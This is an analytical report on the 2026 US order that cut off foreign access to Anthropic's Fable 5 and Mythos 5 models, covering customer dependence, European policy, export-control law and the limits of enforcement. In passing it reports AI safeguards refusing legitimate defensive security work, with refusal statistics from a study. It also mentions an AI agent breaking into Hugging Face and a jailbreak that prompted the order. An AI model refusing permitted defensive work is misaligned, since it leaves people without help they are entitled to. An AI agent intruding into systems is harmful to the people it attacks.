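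Customers also have fewer alternatives if developers act on each other's suspicions. After the July campaign, OpenAI shared its findings with other developers, which is a sensible way to stop an organised group from moving to the next provider. But if the leading companies all banned the same people, a researcher wrongly included could lose access to every comparable model. An appeal to any one company might fail because its staff were relying on another company's evidence. Companies that share such findings should therefore give people a single place to challenge them, and all should act on any correction.

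## The case against depending on access that can be withdrawn

Even with a good appeal procedure, customers must do without the model while they wait for an answer. Some critics of the June directive therefore want customers to depend less on models that anyone else can switch off. They include Europeans who want domestic models and supporters of open-weight models. Many companies also try to reduce this dependence without joining the political argument.

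The shutdown itself probably did little economic damage in Europe, and the concerns raised in two European articles are mostly about what the next cut-off might do. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), published by the Dutch outlet IO+ three days after the shutdown, noted that the models were too new for any European company to have built its business around them. It still called the order an unprecedented warning, because it showed that a foreign government could end a software service overnight. *AI-modeller klassas som vapen. Så drabbas svenska företag och användare* (2026), from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, raised the concern that Sweden could lose the models it needs for defence just as attackers get better ones.

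### How one cut-off weakens the next

A government or developer can pressure a customer by cutting off access to a model only if losing it would harm the customer. Suppose an advanced US model earns a German manufacturer €20,000 a month more than the best alternative, and losing it without warning would cost €300,000. The manufacturer should keep the model if it expects a cut-off once in ten years, since the risk then costs an average of €2,500 a month, but it should switch to the alternative if it comes to expect one every year, since the risk then costs €25,000 a month.

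But the company would do better to keep the US model and prepare a backup. If the backup reduces the loss from a cut-off to €60,000, even one cut-off a year costs an average of only €5,000 a month, plus the cost of maintaining the backup. The company is then much harder to pressure, even though it still sends all its requests to the US model, so the threat of withdrawal can weaken well before sales fall.

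When OpenAI bans an account for stealing its models' reasoning, an honest company learns little about its own risk, because it can avoid a ban by following the rules. Foreign customers learned more from the June directive, because none of them could have avoided it by behaving well. Fable 5's return may have reassured some of them, but only partly, because the Commerce Department could bring the restrictions back.

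US officials have already accepted this reasoning for computer chips. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) says the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 because it thought restricting supply would give the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. With AI models, Washington could lose oversight as well as sales, because the provider can no longer monitor a customer that moves to a model on its own servers, and nobody can ban that customer if it later misuses the model.

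### Planning for a sudden loss

After the shutdown, security specialists advised companies to prepare for another one. Victor Wieczorek of the consultancy GuidePoint Security suggested mixing advanced, older and open-weight models, or running some in the cloud and others in-house, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. He said people were planning better than ever. Joanna Chen, security chief at the password-manager company Dashlane, recommended isolating data in advance and building systems that let a team swap one model for another.

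A company can prepare for losing access by putting its own software between its applications and the model, so that it can switch providers by changing a setting. Testing the backup is harder. A prompt that works well on one model may produce worse answers on another, and a company would want to find this out before it loses its main supplier.

Which backup a company needs depends on the kind of cut-off it fears.

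| Backup | Developer bans the company | US order against one model | US order barring foreigners from all advanced US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Fails | Works | Works only if the order spares older models |
| Model from another US developer | Works, unless developers share bans | Works | Fails |
| Model hosted by a European developer | Works | Works | Works |
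| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | Works | Works | Works |

Nobody has issued an order as broad as the one in the last column. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so even the cheapest backup would have kept most customers working. A European developer could also withdraw its own model, so companies that want protection against withdrawal by any supplier need a copy of a model that they control.

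Some large companies already use several suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside US and European ones, and Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. This makes them less vulnerable, but Raconteur doesn't say when they started or whether the shutdown changed anything. The researchers it interviewed said most European businesses still choose AI mainly for performance and price. The software company SAP argued that same month that fully local infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable.

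### Europe's plans and Europe's money

In response to the shutdown, the European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. On 7 July, the Commission went further in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning that Europe would remain a vulnerable user of foreign systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

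The Commission's main promise on access is guidance, due by the end of 2026, on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills. It should include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. The guidance will not impose new obligations on developers, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the plan would bring no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

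Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes the EU's plan as mostly recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with US companies. If so, Europe would be responding to its dependence on revocable access partly by seeking more of that access. Bertuzzi reported in July that the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained restricted access to Mythos after intense lobbying. The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) suggests that the EU did not get access to the newest version until September.

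Europe's funded programmes are much smaller than its ambition requires. The Commission counts about €200 million for AI-based cybersecurity research in its current long-term budget, and part of another €100 million for defence technology companies. It has also awarded time on European supercomputers to a group building an open-source model. The Commission estimates that frontier AI made in Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros, largely from private investors. The €200 million is at most about a thousandth of that. It also comes from programmes that existed before June, and the Commission had begun consulting on a large investment fund nine days before the shutdown. None of this spending is clear evidence that Europe reacted to the order.

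European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build its own AI models. The Decoder quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos, and wants it to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several developers of its own, because companies may stop releasing open-weight models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity to catch up.

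Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, proposes that Europe build up its computing power and negotiate firmer access. She notes that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, against more than 75% in America, and wants Europe's share to reach 20% within five years. European countries would invite US companies to build data centres in return for firm access agreements. They would also bargain alongside countries such as South Korea and Japan, which supply parts of the chip industry.

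A contract with a developer would be weak protection against a government order. If a European company had had such a contract with Anthropic in June, Anthropic would still have risked criminal penalties by honouring it. A promise from the US government would be more valuable. According to Reiners, the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, made guaranteed access his top request when he went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, but he returned without it.

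Reiners still thinks Europe's fears are overblown. He argues that officials used export controls because they had no other tool for dealing with a suspected jailbreak, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but foreign customers lose the model whatever the motive is. Reiners himself recommends that the US guarantee access, partly because Europeans may otherwise turn to cheaper Chinese models.

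### Security teams that turned to Chinese models

Security researchers have a more immediate reason to want their own model. Some told TechCrunch in July 2026 that refusals and vetting had led them to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM, from the Beijing developer Z.ai. The best-documented example is Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open-weight models.

In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials. To find out what the agent had done, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried advanced hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advises other defenders to vet a capable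 local model before they need one, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face benefits when people use open-weight models, but its advice is still sensible. Another team described similar refusals in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, after Fable 5's safeguards flagged the team's request to scan its own software for security problems.

These cases suggest that the problem is real, but they don't show how common it is. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured this using 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell found no refusals for log analysis,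 the task on which Hugging Face got stuck, presumably because the students' logs contained less attack code. The paper was published in March, so newer models may refuse more or less often.

Frequent refusals don't always call for a local model. Hugging Face still had its accounts and needed only a model with looser safeguards. OpenAI soon admitted the company to Trusted Access, as Soni and Singh reported for Reuters. That helps with refusals but makes Hugging Face dependent on a status OpenAI can remove. The June directive worried defenders for the same reason. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the directive set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

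Soni and Singh also reported that GLM-5.2 had climbed rapidly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a model router. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, so the timing fits the dependence argument. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading US models it rivalled, so developers would have tried it even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

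### The drawbacks of a local model

Most security teams can't afford to build and run a frontier-class model themselves, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. Downloading a model avoids the cost of development, but someone still has to buy or rent the hardware and keep it secure. The downloaded model may also be less capable. CAISI (2026), the US government's model-testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a US model released four months earlier. A model at that level would often be good enough for a team reading attack logs during a break-in.

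Local models remove some security risks and add others. By using one, Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and the credentials stolen from it on its own servers, which it couldn't have done with a hosted model. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. An intruder who gained access to a company's copy could use it for that with no outside provider watching.

Customers could also lose their supply of new open-weight models. In July, Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its export blacklist, and Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to the newer GLM-5.3, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Copies that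 companies have already downloaded would keep working but fall behind newer models. Companies that self-host therefore risk a slow decline instead of a sudden loss, which makes planning much easier.

The defenders' move to GLM is weak evidence of what attackers do. The defenders left hosted models because safeguards blocked legitimate work, while an attacker may care more about staying anonymous or may use whatever already works. The agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's technology, not on a Chinese model.

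### What would show that the lever is wearing out

A useful test would compare how foreign and American customers changed their spending after 12 June. A cheaper Chinese model appeals to both groups, but only foreign customers need fear an order based on nationality. A much larger shift among foreign customers would suggest that this fear matters. OpenRouter's charts can't settle the question, because they don't count models that companies run on their own servers.

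Procurement records would show preparations that don't affect usage. Worried buyers might ask for a second supplier, a shorter contract, or the right to stop paying if a government order interrupts the service. Results from backup drills would be even better evidence. If a bank can move its work to another model in an afternoon, threatening to cut it off achieves very little, even if it normally sends every request to Claude. If most foreign buyers still have one supplier and no tested backup in a year, the threat of withdrawal will probably be as strong as it is now.

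Security teams could add their own records of refusals, which Cisco Talos already recommends keeping. If a team left because of refusals, developers may be able to win it back by loosening safeguards for vetted users. Looser safeguards would do much less to win back a team that left because it feared another shutdown.

Another cut-off would be the most direct test, because it would show how quickly customers switched, how much work they lost and how many came back. The June cut-off is a poor baseline because few customers had had time to depend on Fable 5.

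## Does export-control law cover the use of a hosted model?

No court has ruled on whether the June directive was lawful, a question that matters to customers preparing for another order like it. The directive stands only if the export rules cover the model, letting a person use the model counts as exporting it, and Commerce can impose the control by private letter. A challenger needs to defeat only one of these points, but also has to find a court willing to hear the case.

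### What Lutnick's letter relied on

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS administers under that act. That section lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of the kind of military-intelligence risk that Lutnick cited.

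The letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

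BIS uses is-informed letters to stop sales that worry it without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Commerce has done this fairly regularly with chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, as Just Security explains, and a public restriction often follows. Those letters typically concern specific buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic barred nearly everyone outside the United States from using models that had been free of export restrictions. Just Security therefore calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this use unprecedented.

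The early commentaries disagree partly because they appeared at different times. Just Security and Rozenshtein, whose analysis appeared in Lawfare on 15 June, had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security described a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick had used the one on military intelligence. Charlie Bullock read the letter before it was public and called it mostly "legalese". The one-line summary published with his post, *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (2026), describes but does not endorse Commerce's theory that access to Fable requires an individual export licence.

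### Is the model a controlled item?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology. The government's best argument is that section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce didn't have to put Fable 5 on a control list first. The model's weights are a good candidate for such an item, and Rozenshtein thinks they fit export law most clearly.

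In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Department's control list. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. BIS removed the entry on weights only in the regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight describes, though several commentaries treat the rule as having ended with the announcement. Commerce therefore still had a control on weights in its rulebook in June. The policy analyst Chris McGuire noted in an interview with ChinaTalk that it was odd for the administration to ignore one set of controls on models while introducing another.

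The old rule wouldn't have solved the government's problem, because it covered weights and Lutnick's letter covers the "model". If "model" means the weights, the letter fits the regulations fairly well but doesn't apply to ordinary users, who never receive them. If it means the running service, the letter applies to those users, but Commerce has to explain how a service counts as an item. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

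The definition of technology is a bigger problem. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another product, such as the plans for making a particular chip. Rozenshtein quotes the regulations as using the word "necessary", while Mayer Brown says that the statute uses "necessary" and the regulations use "required". Under either word, one would expect Commerce to name the product the information is for, but the letter names none.

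Anthropic might also have been able to rely on section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. The Harvard Law Review blog essay calls this exception plausible. Anthropic kept the weights private, which seems to count against it. But if Commerce insists that giving someone access to Fable 5 releases the model to them, then Anthropic had already released it to a very large public by 12 June, which sounds a lot like wide dissemination. The government could reply that access isn't release, but that would undercut any claim that Anthropic exports the model by giving foreign users access. The exception would do little for Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners.

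### Does an answer export the model?

Fable 5 users receive answers from Anthropic's servers, not the model's weights. Treating that as an export is the weakest part of the government's case, mainly because of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said over the years.

BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the software or the technology behind it. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and the cloud industry had relied on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

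A 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either, because a release has to reveal the technology. A Fable user sees no weights, source code or design. The Harvard essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

The government could answer that using a model does reveal something about it, since rivals can learn from its answers through distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering a compiled program. With effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code, which people can't easily read, towards the source code that programmers wrote. Yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be strange to treat chatbot answers more strictly,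 since they reveal less about the product than a complete compiled program does. Distillation also takes a very large number of prompts, so it might justify limiting bulk use but would hardly justify banning someone from asking one question.

Rozenshtein makes a better argument for the government, which is that an individual answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed for, say, software that carries out cyberattacks. The user has then clearly received that information, because the answer is on their screen.

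The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter imposes the licence on the two models and doesn't mention their answers. It also argues that an answer the model hasn't written yet is at most potential access, which BIS has said isn't a release. Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He thinks it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, and says the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards can't reliably stop the dangerous answers. On his theory, much of the legal question therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence on that point favours Anthropic.

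Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both doubt that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export, though Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and the essay calls the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain. Alasdair Phillips-Robins goes further in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026), written after the letter's full text became available. He calls the letter "legally deeply flawed" and says there was no export to restrict.

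The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the American government to restrict services, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already use it to cover certain cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce would also struggle to rely on the Treasury's interpretation of the act, because export controls are based on a different law.

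### An engineer in California

Suppose a Brazilian software engineer works in San Jose on a temporary visa. On the afternoon of 12 June she pastes some of her employer's code into Fable 5 and asks what is wrong with it. Nothing leaves the country, so for export controls to apply, Commerce has to treat her use of the model as a deemed export to Brazil.

She receives a list of bugs. Unless giving her access to the model counts as releasing it, Anthropic has released only that list, and it's hard to see what controlled product anyone would need it for. The military-intelligence ground also fits her case poorly, because she works for a California company and Commerce would have to say that her access created an unacceptable risk of helping, for instance, Chinese intelligence.

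The directive doesn't cover a Brazilian in the United States who has a green card. Anthropic's summary of the letter refers to "any foreign national", which would ordinarily include her, but for releases inside the United States the letter uses the regulations' term "foreign person". The Harvard essay describes that definition as excluding citizens and "lawful residents". Rozenshtein is more precise, saying it excludes citizens and lawful *permanent* residents, meaning green card holders, so a temporary visa wouldn't exempt her. A company that sorted its users by passport alone would therefore have blocked people it was free to serve.

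The government's case changes a good deal with the person and what they receive:

| Person | What they receive | The government's best argument | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian employee of Anthropic on a temporary visa, working directly with the weights | The weights | Anthropic is releasing technology to a foreign person | Strong, if the weights are a controlled item |
| Brazilian engineer in San Jose on a temporary visa | A list of bugs | Access to the model is a release of the model | Weak |
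| The same engineer, after a jailbreak | Working exploit code | The answer is itself controlled technology or source code | Arguable, but the letter didn't say this |
| Customer in São Paulo | A list of bugs | The answer crosses a border | Weak, given BIS's cloud opinions |
| Brazilian engineer in San Jose with a green card | Anything | None, since she isn't a foreign person | Fails |

The strongest case for applying export-control law involves the model's weights, but Rozenshtein warns that controlling them could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried officials.

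### Can Commerce impose the control by letter?

The government has a good argument that the statute allows this form of order. Section 4817(b)(1) gives informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, so critics who say that Commerce always needs a published rule are wrong, at least about this section.

But section 4817 applies to technology that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves other departments and public comment. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick what would entitle him to skip that process. Kessler didn't answer that question in his later testimony, because he described BIS's usual practice rather than what the section requires. Unless Commerce identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in some way it hasn't disclosed, this ground looks weak.

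Commerce could instead rely on section 744.22, which requires no such process. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it questions the scope, because section 744.22 covers particular countries and uses and had never supported a licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide.

The best defence of the letter's scope is that a ban covering only users in China would be easy to evade, since an intelligence officer from Beijing can sign up from Singapore under a false name. That's true, but the same applies to almost anything sold online, and accepting the argument would turn every rule about particular countries into a rule about the whole world. It also doesn't explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, since the company knew who they were.

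It's normal for an is-informed letter to bind one company. The objection to singling out Anthropic is about what makes a technology essential to national security. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer describes two tests. A government might control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it might control any model that has a dangerous ability, even if several others have it. Anthropic relied on the first test when it showed that rival models could reproduce Amazon's findings. That evidence is irrelevant under the second test, which Commerce may have used.

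Hoefer thinks both tests are defensible. The second is easier for officials to apply, because they don't have to know what every other model in the world can do, and he expects this to make them favour the broader control. He also worries that single orders will accumulate until they work like a general rule that nobody wrote. That hasn't happened so far, since there has been only one letter, which lasted 18 days.

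Commerce also has a public way to impose a new control. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in the control list. Every developer would then know which features were controlled. This would have been difficult on the afternoon of 12 June, but Commerce could have started while the models were off.

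### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, in addition to their export, re-export and transfer. It was aimed mainly at Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips but rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Two Republican and two Democratic senators are sponsoring the Senate version.

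The bill had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed its progress on 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Critics of the directive see the bill as an admission that BIS could not already regulate remote access, since Congress wouldn't need to give it a power it had. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both make this point. It is stronger because BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

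The government can reply that Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt, and that a bill one chamber has passed doesn't change what the 2018 act means. Judges do tend not to read much into unfinished legislation. BIS's own conduct is better evidence, because it told companies for years that cloud services weren't exports and then asked for the power to regulate them.

The bill would fix the weakest part of the government's argument by authorising BIS to control remote access to items subject to the regulations. It wouldn't address the other parts, so the government would still have to show that a hosted model is such an item.

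### The November rule on chips

In November, BIS issued a regulation on remote access to chips without waiting for Congress to pass the new statute. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as covering chips and servers, not models.

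The rule does reach some AI services indirectly. It covers data-centre customers that train models or provide them for companies based in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia might therefore need permission if one of its customers runs a chatbot for a large Chinese firm. The engineer in San Jose is unaffected if the servers she uses are in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips inside them.

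BIS may be more confident in its powers than it was in January, but it still tied the new rule to physical goods. Chips shipped to Malaysia cross a border, and BIS is attaching a condition to how people use them afterwards, whereas a model on a server in Virginia stays in the country. Even for chips, WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

BIS also claims that a rule it issued in October 2023 already prohibited much of this remote computing. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies that believed they were acting lawfully. If BIS can interpret an existing rule to cover chip rental, it might one day do the same for hosted models.

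### Can a court review the order?

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

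Legion dropped the case after access returned, and the judge never ruled on the issues it raised. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The case would have been harder to win than an ordinary challenge to a government agency. People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge examine the agency's reasons and evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's actions under it from that law, including the provisions on judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington left a Chinese textile company on Commerce's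 export blacklist with only a much narrower claim, that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

The outcome could therefore depend on whether Commerce's reading of the law must be correct or only plausible. Under ordinary review, Commerce could lose because the Harvard essay's reading of "release" is better than its own. Under the narrower test, it might win because Rozenshtein's theory about answers is at least arguable. A challenger's best arguments would be those where Commerce seems to have ignored a clear limit, such as the identification process in section 4817.

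Constitutional claims are still available. An American user could argue that the order violated the First Amendment by cutting them off from information. The engineer in San Jose could probably argue the same, but a customer in São Paulo probably couldn't. The government would answer that it was restricting a hacking tool, not opinions. Anthropic could argue that officials denied it due process, or that they were punishing it for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The punishment claim would depend on evidence of motive. Hegseth's public celebration of the order would support that claim, though the government's early decision to lift the order would weaken it.

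In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined the record behind the company's designation as a supply-chain risk and called it "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The designation rested on different legal powers from the June directive, so the order doesn't show that the directive was unlawful. It does suggest that Commerce might prefer not to show a court its own file.

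The Commerce Department can usually avoid a court ruling on an order by withdrawing it. A court will often then dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the State Department stopped refusing an arms maker's export licences while the appeal was pending. The judges dismissed the appeal and threw out the lower court's decision, so the next exporter had no ruling to use. The lawsuits over President Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat ended in a similar way after President Biden revoked the orders, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

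A company can sometimes continue its case by showing that the government is likely to do the same thing again. Legion had some support for that argument, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement and never conceded that he had lacked the power to impose it. In his 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports, because of the risks the models "now presented". But Legion had its model back, and a small company has little reason to pay for a long lawsuit over a principle. Anthropic had a bigger stake and more money, but it had to keep working with the officials it would have been suing.

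### What would settle it

A court ruling, published regulation or statute could settle at least part of the question. As of early December 2026, none seems to deal with access to hosted models.

A ruling is the least likely to come soon, because it requires an order still in effect and a plaintiff who continues the lawsuit after the government offers a deal. If Commerce sends another letter, the developer's best chance of getting a ruling would be to request an emergency injunction within days, before negotiations make the case moot. A judge deciding that request would have to address whether access is an export, if only provisionally.

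Developers would at least learn from a regulation how BIS interprets the law. BIS could state that access to certain models counts as a release, describe those models, and ask for comments. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but only on the chip rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even a clear regulation could fail in court if the statute doesn't cover remote access.

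Only Congress can remove that doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would be the smaller change. The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid the export question, because an order under it wouldn't depend on whether any user was foreign, but it probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5. Congress would have to write new legislation to cover that. Until it does, Commerce can send the same letter again, and a developer that thinks the letter is unlawful will have to decide within hours whether to risk criminal penalties by ignoring it.

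## Does a cut-off reach the people it is aimed at?

Even a lawful cut-off can fail in two ways. The provider may be unable to identify the intended targets, or the targets may switch to another model. For example, OpenAI could correctly identify a thief and ban him within the hour, and he might still complete the theft using a downloaded model.

### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

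The June directive covered foreign nationals and did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models instead of trying to sort its users by nationality.

Anthropic had little choice but to shut down access if it wanted to obey that evening. Location and payment data don't show citizenship, and the company's identity policy took effect only on 8 July, so in June it seems not to have verified the nationality of the great majority of its users. Nobody could have collected and checked hundreds of millions of documents in the roughly five hours between the letter and the shutdown, and each foreigner the company missed might have counted as a violation.

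Blocking access from every country except the United States would have been quick, but it would not have cut off foreigners living in the United States, whom the order expressly covered.

### What a selective cut-off would need

To cut off only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check Americans too, because it could confirm that a user was exempt only by seeing proof. A driving licence wouldn't normally be enough, since most don't record citizenship. A green card or a passport would do, but many Americans don't have a passport. Even a check that wrongly rejected only 1% of users would cut off two million people if 200 million went through it.

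Dual nationals complicate the check. An American who also holds Irish citizenship isn't a foreign person, but if she uploads her Irish passport, the system will record her as Irish. The provider would therefore have to ask everyone with a foreign document whether they also had US citizenship or a green card, and verify the answer. If an order covered only a few countries, the provider would also need to know which status a person acquired last, which one passport can't establish. Someone born in China who later became Canadian, for example, counts as Canadian under the deemed-export rule.

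Checking citizenship alone might not have been enough either. Lutnick's letter also required a licence to send the models out of the United States. If an answer counts as an export, that requirement, read literally, would cover answers to an American on holiday in Paris. A careful provider would have had to check both the user's citizenship and their location.

A cut-off is harder to apply to company accounts than to personal ones because the provider often doesn't know who is behind a request. Greenberg Traurig warns that controls on direct logins would miss requests from internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts to the model. For example, a software company's staff in Toronto might use an in-house sales tool every day without knowing that it runs on Fable 5. Some tools also switch automatically to the newest model, or to a substitute when one is busy. Greenberg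 Traurig advises companies to find all these connections and check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can use a restricted model, even indirectly.

In practice, the provider would have to make each customer certify that it had done this work. A certificate is only as reliable as the customer's records, and a shop that uses the model to answer questions on its website has no record of its visitors' citizenship. The shop would have to stop using the model or ask visitors for their passports.

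The provider's own staff are the easiest group to sort, because American employers already check the status of the people they hire. Enforcing the rule inside an AI company would still take work, because engineers reach a model through test systems, monitoring tools and automated jobs as well as the public app. The company would have to restrict all of these, and the people it shut out might include those who understood them best.

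A security key would help with none of this, because the same key is sold in Seoul and Seattle. A document check helps somewhat, at least with users who are honest about who they are, but it reduces users' privacy. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and a nationality check would have added passport details to those stored conversations.

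Ansari describes a similar difficulty with extending "know your customer" rules from banking to AI. Proposals mostly concern companies that rent computing power to train models, and these companies are few, large and easy to identify. Requests to a finished model are small and extremely numerous, and programs often generate them automatically. Checking them also intrudes more on privacy, because each one records what somebody wanted to know.

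Nationality did not reliably show who worked for the military-intelligence services that the government said it feared. If 10,000 of 100 million foreign users had worked for such services, a perfect nationality check would have cut off 9,999 harmless people for each target. It would also have missed any American whom one of those services paid to type in its questions.

### Starting from a list of approved organisations

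In late June the government partly solved the problem by letting Anthropic serve a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, so nationality no longer mattered inside an approved organisation. Officials had to judge more than 100 institutions instead of hundreds of millions of people, and those institutions already knew who worked for them.

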